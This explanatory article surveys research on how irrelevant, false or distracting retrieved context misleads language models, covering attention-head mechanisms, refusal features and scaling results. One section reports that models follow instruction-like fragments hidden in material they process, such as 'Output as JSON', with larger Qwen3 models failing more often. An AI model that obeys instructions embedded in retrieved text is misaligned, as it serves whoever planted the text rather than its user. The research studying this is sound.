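The earlier passage, in which the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917, supports the false answer "Taiwan" and not the true answer "Germany". Longpre and colleagues use "hallucinate" to mean ignoring the passage and repeating a memorized answer, so for them "Germany" is the hallucination. It is also a hallucination under Oumi's definition, which is a claim that the context doesn't support. If a hallucination is instead defined as a false claim, "Taiwan" is the hallucination.

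There are good reasons not to call "Taiwan" a hallucination. The model didn't invent anything, and we wouldn't say that someone who believed a misprint in an encyclopedia was hallucinating. The remedy is also different, since the source needs correcting. And some tasks require the model to repeat what it reads, as when an accurate summary of the passage has to mention Taiwan.

An accurate summary of a false passage is still true, because it only makes a claim about what the passage says. The same goes for an attributed statement such as "according to this document, the US declared war on Taiwan". The problem arises when someone asks about the world and the model gives the document's error as its own answer, without attribution or warning. This was the most common failure in the tests by Luo and colleagues.

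The claim that the source alone is to blame is also weak when the model could have answered correctly without the source, as GPT-4o did in every case behind the 60.8% figure in *ClashEval*. The claim is stronger for invented news, where the model may have no way to check the facts. Even then, a model can report that it found only one source, or point out a discrepancy, as ChatGPT did with Ray's invented update. If the prompt forbids the model to use its own knowledge, the system's designer bears more of the responsibility.

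Testing only for support would give a hallucination rate of zero to a system that faithfully copied every falsehood in its sources, and would penalize one that corrected them from memory. A test only for truth doesn't show what caused an error, and it counts a mistake copied from a reputable source the same as an invented one. The disagreement is largely about whether "hallucination" should describe the harm to the reader or the fault in the model.

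For someone who relies on the answer, the harm from a falsehood matters more than whether the context supported it, so it makes sense to call a repeated falsehood a hallucination and record the support separately. If the context supported the falsehood, this suggests a problem with the source or with how the model handles conflicts. Otherwise, the model may have invented the claim or misread the context.

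## What happens inside the model when unhelpful context is added?

Unhelpful context changes the scores that a model gives to possible next words. Words in the context get higher scores, and the right answer's score can fall even when the context suggests no alternative. Researchers have traced part of each effect to small groups of attention heads, mostly by disabling heads and measuring what changes. They have also found internal signals that track whether a model recognizes a name, and these signals affect whether the model declines to answer.

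### How context reaches the answer

A model keeps a list of numbers for each token in its prompt and updates the lists layer by layer. It then predicts the next token from the last token's list. In "The capital of Germany is", the last token is "is", and its list at first contains nothing about Germany, so that information has to come from earlier positions. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that attention layers move information between positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process it within each position.

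An attention layer has many heads working in parallel. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all. At the last position, each head does the following:

1. It compares the last position with every position up to that point and gives each one a weight. The weights add up to 1.
2. It takes information from each position in proportion to its weight.
3. It adds the total to the last position's list.

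In symbols, head $h$ writes

$$o_h = \sum_p \alpha_p\, w_{h,p},$$

where $\alpha_p$ is the weight of position $p$ and $w_{h,p}$ is what the head takes from there. A retrieved passage simply adds more positions, and any weight they receive leaves less for the question.

After the last layer, the model compares the finished list with a stored direction for every token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the higher the token's logit. The odds between two tokens $a$ and $b$ depend only on the difference between their logits:

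$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = e^{\ell_a - \ell_b}.$$

To measure what a context $c$ does to a token $t$, researchers subtract the token's logit for the question $q$ alone from its logit with the context in front. This is the score shift:

$$\Delta \ell_t = \ell_t(c, q) - \ell_t(q).$$

### Words that gain score by appearing

Niu and colleagues found that a token's logit rises merely because it appeared in the context, an effect they named contextual entrainment. They put a sentence or a single word before simple factual prompts and tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. Even one random word had the effect. For example, putting "Promotion" before a question about the color of a mango's flesh made "Promotion" a more likely answer. Distracting tokens usually started with probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the context could multiply these by 10 to 100.

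Researchers already knew of induction heads, which are attention heads that copy repeated sequences. If "A B" appears in a text and "A" comes up again, these heads promote "B". Entrainment doesn't need this repetition, and its strength also depends on the meaning of the context. False statements had the strongest effect. For example, "Japan is in Africa" raised the score of "Africa" as the continent of Greece more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the score of "Asia". Niu and colleagues see this as a warning about misinformation, but they don't explain why false statements have a stronger effect.

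To find the heads responsible, they gave every head in Llama-3.1-8B an on-off switch. They then trained the switches to widen the gap between the logits of the right answer and the distracting token while turning off as few heads as possible. Depending on the type of fact, this turned off about 3% to 10% of the heads. For questions about capital cities, 36 heads were enough, with these average results on test questions:

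| | Logit of the right answer | Logit of the distracting token | Rank of the distracting token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 19.51 | 8.75 | 1,757 |
| With context | 20.68 | 12.99 | 38 |
| With context, 36 heads off | 21.21 | 8.01 | 1,290 |

Turning the heads off almost eliminated the distracting token's gain. It also left a wider gap than without any context, which makes sense because the training rewarded a wide gap, not a return to normal. It had little effect on other abilities; accuracy on translation and spelling tests with examples in the prompt fell by at most 3 percentage points.

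The right answer ranked first in all three conditions. Context reduced its average logit lead over the distracting token from 10.76 to 7.69. The odds in its favor fell from about 47,000:1 to about 2,200:1, so the distracting token was still very unlikely. Entrainment matters more when the lead is small. When Llama was asked to complete a sentence about Nigeria's capital after "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", the first part of "Abuja" led "Berlin" by only 0.86, or about 2.4:1. "Berlin" wasn't in the context, so context can also promote words that the model associates with what the context contains.

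Niu and colleagues concluded that each type of fact has its own entrainment heads, because every search found a different set. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, looked for overlap across 19 types of relation, including capitals, colors and parts of objects. They searched all the types together and kept the 80 most important heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Searches on single types had already found 75 of them. Disabling the shared 80 worked about as well as disabling a set chosen for the type being tested, and it harmed performance less on prompts without a distractor. Heads that few searches found had almost no effect. The different sets therefore seem to share a core group of heads, and Zheng and Shi found the same pattern in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

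This is encouraging for RAG, where nobody knows in advance what types of fact a prompt will contain. But disabling these heads does not restore most of the lost accuracy. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) measured entrainment for whole sentences and had models write out their answers. Across three base models and their instruction-tuned versions, average accuracy was 74.1% without context. It fell to 55.9% after a true sentence about something else ("Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo) and to 46.5% after a false sentence about the subject ("Tokyo is part of France"). In the base version of Gemma-2-9B, however, the true sentence lowered accuracy more than the false one did.

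Liu and Chu then disabled the 2% to 4% of heads that their searches found most often. This cut entrainment by almost half, from 2.02 to 1.11 on their scale. In the same test, accuracy with a true but unhelpful sentence rose from 60.7% to 64.5%, compared with 77.5% without any context. So the intervention recovered less than a quarter of the lost accuracy. The remaining entrainment may explain the rest of the loss, or context may also do harm in some other way.

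### Why "Berlin" loses support

Kukreja and colleagues, in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked at the right answer's own score. A distracting word can make the right answer less probable just by gaining score, but that doesn't explain why the right answer's logit should fall. The table shows the score shift of "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is", with its effect on the odds against a rival whose logit stays the same:

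| Context | Score shift | Odds of "Berlin" against an unchanged rival |
|---|---|---|
| Gold: "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 | About 120 times higher |
| Counterfactual: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | -2.6 | About 13 times lower |
| Related: "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 | About 6 times higher |
| Irrelevant: "Computers are useful." | -1.1 | About 3 times lower |
| Irrelevant: "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | -2.3 | About 10 times lower |
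| Random: "Calculator." | -0.2 | About 1.2 times lower |

The last column comes from the formula for the odds. A shift of -2.3 multiplies them by

$$e^{-2.3} \approx 0.10.$$

Suppose that the right answer, "Berlin", has a probability of 90% and its only rival has 10%, so the odds are 9 to 1 in its favor. Adding the longer sentence about computers, which names no city, would reduce the odds to 0.9 to 1. "Berlin" would then have a probability of about 47%, slightly less than its rival's 53%.

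But real rivals rarely keep the same logit. Kukreja and colleagues also report average shifts over many facts, along with the change in the right answer's lead over its strongest rival. The short context was an unrelated fact and the long one an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph of about 100 tokens:

| | Short: answer's logit | Short: lead over best rival | Long: answer's logit | Long: lead over best rival |
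|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | -1.45 | -0.28 | -1.88 | -1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | -0.71 | -0.11 | -1.57 | -0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | -0.48 | -0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | -0.53 | -0.53 | -1.23 | -0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | -0.38 | -0.32 | -1.72 | -1.26 |

In Llama, the short context lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45, but the strongest rival's logit fell almost as much, so the right answer's odds against it fell by only about a quarter. If the rival's logit had not changed, those odds would have fallen more than fourfold. The change in the right answer's logit alone can therefore exaggerate the danger of an unrelated sentence. In Qwen, the short context helped. The long paragraph reduced the right answer's lead over its strongest rival in all five models, and by much more.

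Kukreja and colleagues found that the unrelated text barely changed the information about Germany that the model's MLP layers add at the position of the word "Germany". The model also didn't seem to mistake "computers" for a possible answer. The attention heads that locate answers in the context put about 1% of their attention on unrelated text, compared with 19% to 27% on a correct answer when a sentence in the context stated it.

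They then looked for heads with two features: they attended to the unrelated text, and they contributed less to the right answer when it was present. Kukreja and colleagues call these intrusion heads. For each one, they separated what it took from the context ($P_h$) from what it took from everywhere else, mainly the question ($U_h$):

$$o_h = P_h + U_h.$$

The added context directly promoted distracting words but had almost no direct effect on the right answer. The clearest case is GPT-2 XL, where the direct support of 20 selected heads for the right answer fell by 2.95, and only 0.04 of that drop came from the context. Their support for distracting words rose by 7.08, of which 5.22 came from the context. So "Berlin" loses score mainly because the heads pass on less support from the question, not because the word "computers" pushes it down.

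One likely reason is that each head's attention weights must add up to 1, so any attention to the unrelated text has to come from elsewhere. In GPT-2 XL, the heads moved about a quarter of their attention to the unrelated text, partly from the words that specify the relation, such as "capital". This can't fully explain what happened in Llama, because almost all the diverted attention came from a marker at the start of the text, and the largest loss was in what the heads took from the last position. Earlier layers had probably already changed the information stored at that position.

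The heads also matter more in some models than in others. Kukreja and colleagues left the unrelated text in the prompt but replaced the output of the 20 top-scoring heads with their output for the question alone. With a short context, this recovered 93% of the logit the right answer had lost in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, but only 24% in Llama-3.1-8B and 18% in Mistral-7B. Doing the same with random sets of 20 heads recovered less than 5%, so the selected heads matter, but most of the loss in the newer models must involve other parts of the network.

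### Masking ten heads, or restoring the final state

Kukreja and colleagues stopped about ten intrusion heads per model from attending to the context at the last position. Turning the heads off completely would also have removed their useful contribution from the question. Each head's attention weights must still add up to 1, so its remaining weights increase. For example, if a head had given 25% of its attention to the context, its other weights would grow by a third.

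They chose the heads once, on simple factual prompts, and excluded any that were also important for finding evidence. They then tried the same heads on four harder benchmarks with added distractors. A second intervention replaced the whole list at the last position, in a late layer, with the list from a clean run without the distractors. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each recovered:

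| Benchmark | Distractors | About ten heads masked | Clean state restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | Irrelevant quantities in a math problem | 57.3% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | One irrelevant sentence in a math problem | 58.5% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | Extra Wikipedia paragraphs beside the two needed | 48.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | Extra abstracts beside the one needed | 63.3% | 99.3% |
| Average | | 56.9% | 97.6% |

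The HotpotQA results are the closest to ordinary RAG, because the evidence was always in the prompt. With eight extra paragraphs, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 68% to 18%. Masking 1% of the heads raised it to 47%, a large gain for a change that requires no retraining. But with four extra paragraphs, accuracy fell to 44% and masking made no difference. A fuller breakdown of the PubMedQA results gives an average recovery of 45.3%, not 63.3%, which would lower the overall average to about 52%.

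It is also unclear why masking works so well on these benchmarks. On simple factual prompts, masking ten heads in Llama raised the right answer's logit by only 0.009 with a short unrelated context and 0.015 with a long one, in both cases less than 1% of the drop the context had caused. Perhaps these heads matter more when a prompt contains several long passages.

Masking more heads doesn't help. When Kukreja and colleagues masked 20, including some that also retrieve evidence, recovery fell to 30.5%. The mask also doesn't distinguish useful text from useless text. On factual prompts that contained both a statement of the answer and an unrelated sentence, stopping the selected heads from attending to either one made the right answer less likely in three of the five models. Masking only the unrelated sentence avoids this problem, but a system that could identify that sentence could delete it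 instead.

A more basic limitation of restoring the clean state is that the model must also process the prompt without the distractors, and anyone who can do that can use the answer from that run. Kukreja and colleagues therefore present the method as a diagnostic tool. Even for diagnosis, the 97.6% recovery is less informative than it looks, because in Llama they replaced the state at layer 30 of 32. The model had almost finished computing its answer by then, so nearly complete recovery is expected.

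The harm seems to develop mostly after the early layers. In Llama with a short unrelated context, restoring what the first third of the layers wrote to the last position recovered only 6% of the lost logit, compared with 67% for the middle third and 94% for the last third.

### Recognizing a name

Entrainment and intrusion affect which answer a model gives. Whether it answers at all may depend on whether it recognizes the subject of the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Do I Know This Entity?* using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many features. Each feature is a direction in that state, and researchers can strengthen a feature by adding more of its direction.

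Ferrando and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones. One unknown-entity feature responded to the made-up player "Michael Joordan" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while a known-entity feature responded to the real names.

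These features affect refusals. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model refused nearly every question about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it could cause a hallucination. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but it made up an answer when the "known" feature was strengthened.

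Some attention heads in later layers are part of the mechanism. They carry facts about an entity from its name to the last token, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for known names. The effects on refusal were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The effect is stronger in both directions in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) found a direction for familiarity in the model's internal state. Shifting the state one way along it raised refusals on well-known Polish names from 24% to 100%, and shifting it the other way lowered refusals on unknown names from 73% to 0%. But a model can have this signal without acting on it. Qwen3-14B's internal state also distinguished real names from invented ones, yet the model confidently made up answers about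 obscure people and places.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declines to answer unfamiliar questions by default, but circuits that respond to known entities can override this refusal. On this account, the model hallucinates when something wrongly switches off the refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) offers some support. A search through 32,768 features of a small model found one that produces the opening word of a refusal, but none that marks a made-up answer.

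### Could names in the context lower abstention?

Models are sometimes less likely to abstain when given retrieved passages, even if the passages don't contain the answer. One possible reason is entity recognition. A passage might make an obscure name seem familiar to the model without supplying the fact needed to answer the question, and this familiarity could suppress the refusal. Famous names elsewhere in the passage might have a similar effect.

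This is only a hypothesis. Ferrando et al. and Brzezinka used prompts with a single question and no retrieved text, and they changed the model's state directly instead of adding names. The recognition signal also arises at the position of the name, so a famous name in a passage could affect a question about someone else only if attention heads carried its signal to the position where the answer starts. Attention heads do carry other information from unrelated text, so this is possible, but there is no direct evidence that they carry the recognition signal.

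Entrainment is a competing explanation. Refusals often begin with a word such as "Unfortunately", which becomes less likely when the context makes the names it contains more likely. An experiment could distinguish entrainment from recognition by asking about an unknown person after three kinds of passage: one without names, one with famous names, and one that mentions the person but not the answer. If recognition is responsible, the familiarity signal should rise as refusals fall, and reversing that rise should restore the refusals.

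Neither explanation can apply to every case, because in the *Minecraft* experiments a single retrieval usually made models abstain more, even though the passages were full of names from the game.

### How the accounts fit together

Entrainment and intrusion can happen together, since entrainment raises the scores of wrong answers and intrusion lowers the score of the right one. They also appear to involve different attention heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the 20 strongest intrusion heads is among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities. Most of the intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, which contains only three of the entrainment heads.

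The lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because two unrelated sets of these sizes would share only 0.7 heads on average. The comparison also covers only one model and one type of fact, and the methods differ. Niu and colleagues searched for a group of heads that works together, while Kukreja and colleagues scored each head separately. A comparison with the shared heads that Zheng and Shi found would be a better test.

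The findings help explain why passages with a plausible wrong answer mislead models most. Kukreja and colleagues found that the heads that locate answers attend strongly to any candidate of the right type, such as "Madrid" when the answer should be a capital, even if the surrounding sentence isn't about capitals. A hard distractor supplies such a candidate, and entrainment then raises its score further. Intrusion better explains the harm from unrelated text, but unrelated text usually does the least damage in behavioral tests.

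Most of this evidence comes from small open models, because researchers need access to a model's internal state. The experiments that disabled or masked heads used models of about 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. For larger models, Kukreja and colleagues report only the clean-state replacement. An irrelevant sentence lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on math problems from 57.8% to 40.8%, and the replacement raised it to 65.6%. The accuracy loss also occurs in larger models, but it isn't known whether a few heads cause it there. Liu and Chu measured entrainment in models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that it generally weakens with size.

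Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only commercial model in these studies. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The studies of attention heads measured token scores or accuracy without separating false answers from abstentions, so they show how context can weaken a right answer or promote a wrong one, but not how often a model then hallucinates instead of abstaining.

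## Do larger models discard wrong knowledge better?

Larger models are usually better at rejecting false claims about things they learned in training, although the improvement often levels off. They are no better with some kinds of bad context, and on some tests they do worse.

There is a good reason to expect improvement. A larger model can recall more facts, so a false claim is more likely to conflict with something it knows. Logits make the argument more precise. Let $L_0$ be the right answer's lead over a wrong one when the model sees only the question, and let $s$ be the amount by which a misleading context reduces that lead. With the context, the lead is

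$$L = L_0 - s,$$

and the right answer stays ahead as long as $L_0$ is larger than $s$. A model that knows a fact well has a large $L_0$. If it also discounts claims that conflict with what it knows, $s$ should be small. But larger models are also better at picking up patterns from a prompt, which could make $s$ larger.

### Opposite trends in entrainment

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja and colleagues measured how entrainment, the rise in a word's score after it appears in the context, changes with size. They used seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and checked the results on six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion. They then fitted a power law to the average entrainment $E$ of models with $N$ parameters:

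$$E(N) = aN^b.$$

A negative exponent $b$ means that entrainment falls as models grow. A tenfold increase in size multiplies it by $10^b$.

| Context | $b$, Cerebras-GPT | Effect of a tenfold increase | Entrainment at 111M | Entrainment at 13B | $b$, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | -0.33 | × 0.47 | 9.69 | 2.30 | -0.26 |
| Related | -0.13 | × 0.73 | 7.06 | 3.90 | -0.09 |
| Irrelevant | +0.09 | × 1.23 | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.08 |
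| Random | +0.22 | × 1.65 | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.16 |

Between the smallest and largest Cerebras-GPT models, entrainment to a false answer fell by a factor of 4.2, while entrainment to a random word rose by a factor of 2.4. The decline for false answers may not continue in much larger models. In Cerebras-GPT, entrainment to a false answer had already fallen to 2.46 at 2.7 billion parameters, and it was 2.77 and 2.30 in the next two larger models. In Pythia, it was still falling at the largest size.

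Kukreja and colleagues attribute the opposite trends to two processes that both grow stronger as models get larger. One copies words from the context regardless of their meaning, and the other filters out content that conflicts with stored knowledge. "The capital of Germany is Munich" conflicts with stored knowledge, and in larger models the filtering outweighs the copying. "Calculator." makes no claim, so only the copying applies. An unrelated sentence such as "Dolphins are mammals" makes a claim, but it doesn't conflict with anything the model knows about Germany.

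This is plausible, but Kukreja and colleagues inferred the two processes from the scores and didn't look for them inside the models. The raw scores also suggest a simpler partial explanation, because a word's entrainment depends partly on its score without context. Without context, the largest Cerebras-GPT model already gave the false answer a higher score than the smallest did, which accounts for about a third of the fall in counterfactual entrainment. It gave random words a lower score, which accounts for about half of the rise in random entrainment. Perhaps the larger model had simply learned which words name German cities, so it scored "Munich" higher and "calculator" lower.

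A change in score is also different from a wrong answer. The table shows the right answer's average lead over the distracting word in the smallest and largest Cerebras-GPT models:

| | Lead without context ($L_0$) | Reduction ($s$) | Lead with context ($L$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer, 111M | 0.97 | 6.50 | -5.53 |
| False answer, 13B | 2.10 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Random word, 111M | 6.27 | 0.73 | 5.54 |
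| Random word, 13B | 10.42 | 2.18 | 8.24 |

The random word reduced the right answer's lead more in the larger model, but that lead was much larger to begin with. The remaining lead of 8.24 means odds of about 3,800:1 against the random word, compared with about 250:1 in the smallest model. The larger model was therefore less likely to answer with the random word, although Kukreja and colleagues describe larger models as worse at ignoring irrelevant words. Their description is true of the change in score. False claims affected the outcome much more. The 13-billion-parameter model was the only one of the seven in which the right answer stayed ahead of the false one on average.

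Cerebras-GPT and Pythia date from 2023 and were not trained to follow instructions. Newer models follow the pattern less closely. Liu and Chu measured how much more likely a model becomes to repeat a whole sentence after reading it, using 20 models from four families. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reading an opinion statement made each token of that statement about 50 times more likely on average. In the 32-billion model the factor was about 29, a small drop in entrainment for a fiftyfold increase in size. Entrainment also fell for true factual statements, but it rose slightly for counterfactual ones, the opposite of what Kukreja and colleagues found.

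The two results may be compatible, because repeating "Tokyo is part of France" word for word isn't the same as choosing "France" when someone asks where Tokyo is. Liu and Chu also found that an opinion statement in the prompt raised the probability of other opinion statements that weren't in it, and that this effect grew with model size. A larger model may therefore copy less of a passage's wording but be influenced more by its topic.

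### Fewer wrong answers, up to a point

Tests that count wrong answers support the case for size more clearly, at least among small models. When Amiraz and colleagues put a hard distractor beside the gold passage, accuracy fell by this many percentage points:

| Family | 3B | 7B or 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 11.1 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 | 11.4 | 10.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 | 11.5 | 8.7 | not tested |

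The larger models lost less in every family, but most of Llama's improvement came between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Going from 8 to 70 billion reduced the loss by only another 0.8 points, or about 15 of the 1,926 questions, which could be chance. The three Llama models also come from different releases, so size isn't the only difference between them.

The difference between model sizes can be much larger when a distractor appears without the gold passage. The passage that linked "On the Road Again" to *Smokey and the Bandit II* had a distracting effect of 0.97 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.31 for the 8-billion one and 0.04 for the 70-billion one, which was therefore almost certain to abstain. But this is one passage, and the largest model's average loss of almost 6 points shows that other passages still misled it.

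In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee and colleagues compared Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models resisted distractors better, with the biggest improvement between 4 and 8 billion parameters, but the 14-billion and 32-billion models performed almost the same. The pattern was similar whether the added material was a hard distractor, a random document or an unrelated chat history.

Comparisons between families show that a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to mislead. Without a distractor, Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on Musique than OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. But a hard distractor lowered Gemini's score by about 50 percentage points, and gpt-oss-120b's by only about 21, from 85.0% to 64.3%.

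False documents give a similar result. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, turned multiple-choice exam questions into short reference articles that stated the answers, then had a language model write corrupted versions. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama answered 42.3% of the questions correctly without articles, 98.6% with accurate articles, and only 27% with articles containing factual errors. Good results with accurate articles could therefore hide how easily false ones would mislead a weak model.

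Closed-book accuracy did not predict which models would best withstand the corrupted articles. This weakens the argument that models with more knowledge reject more falsehoods, though five models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Yang and colleagues also found that articles with false claims did much more harm than articles that lacked useful information. When given false claims, the models failed to answer between 25% and 72% of the questions they had answered correctly with accurate articles.

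Very small models may have the more basic problem of using any context badly. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) measured how many questions models could answer without context but got wrong once they received it. For models with up to 3 billion parameters, passages chosen to contain the answer did as much harm as noisy ones, within the margin of error. Some of these losses may be correct answers worded differently, since the scoring required an exact match. But if the result is right, part of the improvement between 3 and 8 billion parameters may come from better reading rather than from spotting falsehoods better. Qwen2.5-3B also gained almost nothing from permission to use its own knowledge, scoring 12.5% with that permission and 12.0% without it, compared with 19.5% when it got no passages.

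Small models can also go wrong without repeating the false claim. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* analyzed 2,350 answers that three small models gave after reading a misleading passage. Of these, 59.6% repeated the false claim, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were correct. The models could answer most of the same questions when given the correct passage, but they may not have known the answers without it, so these results don't show how often the misleading passage overrode real knowledge.

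### Text that looks like an instruction

Some unhelpful context contains stray instructions rather than factual claims. A retrieved email may include the note "revise this paragraph", and text copied from a website may include "Output as JSON". Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, tested whether models follow such fragments or treat them as part of the material. In each test, they gave the model one task, such as translating a text or extracting information from it, and hid three instruction-like fragments in that text. To pass, the model had to do the task in the right format and ignore all three.

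Larger Qwen3 models did worse. With reasoning switched off, the average pass rate fell from 66.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 37.6% for the 235-billion-parameter one. The strict scoring makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because a model must ignore all three fragments to pass. A model that ignored each fragment 72% of the time, independently, would pass only about 37% of the time. Still, a 28-point drop is far too large to dismiss, and it appeared whether the task came with the text, in a later message or in the system prompt.

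Su and colleagues argue that larger models look harder for structure in a text and then mistake stray notes for requests. As evidence, they measured the perplexity (how unexpected a text is to a model) of correct responses, which ignored the notes, and bad responses, which followed them. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the bad responses had 2.24 times the perplexity of the correct ones. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.30. However, the bad responses all came from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the correct ones. The ratio may be lower for larger Qwen3 models partly because their writing style is closer to that of the bad responses.

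Knowing more does little to protect a model here. It can know every relevant fact and still follow "Output as JSON", because the instruction doesn't contradict any of them. Still, the biggest commercial models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, generally did better, although none was fully reliable.

### False rules taught by example

Context can also mislead by demonstrating a false rule. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 700 pseudoscientific theories about subjects such as physics, history and statistics, with five test questions for each. Each prompt contained a theory, several worked examples that followed it, and a question that called for the real answer. The wording hinted that the theory was false, for example by describing it as someone's personal theory, but never stated this outright.

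Li and colleagues measured how often a model gave the real answer, as a share of responses that matched either the real answer or the false rule. Among Qwen3 base models, this share fell from 27.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 24.1% at 14 billion. Over the same range, accuracy on an ordinary test of learning from examples rose from 44.9% to 72.3%. The fall is small, but the large gain in learning from examples brought no improvement in the share of real answers. Most of the damage came from the examples. Removing them raised the share of real answers by about 30 points on average, while removing only the statement of the theory raised it by about 8.

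More recent models did better than these base models, with one exception:

| Model | Real answer | False rule | Other | Real answers as a share of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.6% | 40.4% | 10.0% | 55.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.3% | 49.7% | 10.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.2% | 53.2% | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.4% | 54.5% | 8.1% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.4% | 56.5% | 10.1% | 37.1% |
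| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 81.9% | 5.2% | 13.6% |

These results, from September 2026, show that strong models still have the problem. They can't show the effect of size, because the models also differ in training, and OpenAI and Google don't publish how large theirs are. The test may exaggerate how easily wrong examples mislead the models. People who put worked examples in a prompt usually want the model to continue the pattern, so some of the failures may be misreadings of the request. For a RAG system, the results matter most when the retrieved material contains worked examples, such as old calculations that used a wrong formula.

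### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Reasoning gives a model more chances to notice a conflict, but also to build on a false lead. To see which happens, Lee and colleagues had models answer each question five times and sorted the answers by length. Without distractors, longer reasoning was associated with better results on Musique and a customer-service task, but worse results on two other tests. With hard distractors, it was associated with worse results on all four.

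The comparison is between answers to the same question, so harder questions needing more thought can't explain the difference. But this doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes the errors. A distractor may confuse a model early on, causing it both to write more and to get the answer wrong. Consistent with this explanation, Lee and colleagues also found that models reasoned for longer when a distractor resembled the question more closely, but not when the distractor itself was longer.

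The large losses of Gemini 2.5 Pro and other reasoning models show that reasoning doesn't prevent distraction. Lee and colleagues didn't run the same models with reasoning switched off, so their results can't establish whether it makes distraction worse. Su and colleagues did make that comparison in their test with instruction-like text. Reasoning lowered the pass rate of dense Qwen3 models, which use all their parameters (up to about 32 billion) for every token, but raised it for three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of theirs.

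Total size can't explain this difference. Reasoning harmed the model with 32 billion parameters but helped one of the models with 30 billion. The smaller model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. The architecture may matter, as Su and colleagues suggest, or the models may have been trained differently.

The type of added text probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues put gibberish before questions and found that GPT-5.5 changed fewer of its answers when it reasoned more. Gibberish contains no misleading claims, so extra reasoning is less likely to go wrong.

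Tools can make the problem worse. Lee and colleagues let reasoning models work as agents with retrievers and calculators. This improved their scores when there were no distractors, but with distractors the agents did worse than the same models without tools. Lee and colleagues think agents rely too readily on tool results and carry early mistakes into later steps. An agent misled by a distractor may also search for the wrong thing and add more unhelpful material to its context.

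### When the model has nothing to compare

Increasing model size seems to help most with false claims about well-known facts and with passages that suggest a plausible wrong answer. Most of the measured gains appear by the time models reach about 8 billion parameters. Size does not reliably help with stray instructions or demonstrated rules. It helps against a false claim only if the model has learned something that conflicts with the claim.

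This follows from the formula for the lead, because $L_0$ is around zero if a model has never learned the right answer, and any positive $s$ then puts the false answer ahead. Even the largest Cerebras-GPT model's reduction of 1.07 would give the false answer odds of about 3:1. The real reduction would probably be larger, because the claim wouldn't conflict with anything the model had stored.

In Lai and Huang's tests, false passages misled GPT-5.1 far more often about events from after its training data ended than about earlier ones. A larger model trained on the same data would know no more about the later events. It also wouldn't know what is in a company's private contracts or a patient's records, which are the kinds of material people use RAG to search. A model can still use general knowledge to spot an absurd claim, such as a drug dose ten times too high, but not to spot that a contract's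 renewal date is off by a month.

A prompt can also stop a model from using knowledge it has. Fasolino told a small Llama model to answer only from the context, and it returned "Not enough information" when the retrieved passages lacked the answer. Without the instruction or any passages, the model correctly answered that Kaepernick had played for the San Francisco 49ers. A larger model that followed the instruction as strictly would do no better, even if it had more knowledge.

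## Does further training help a model reject wrong knowledge?

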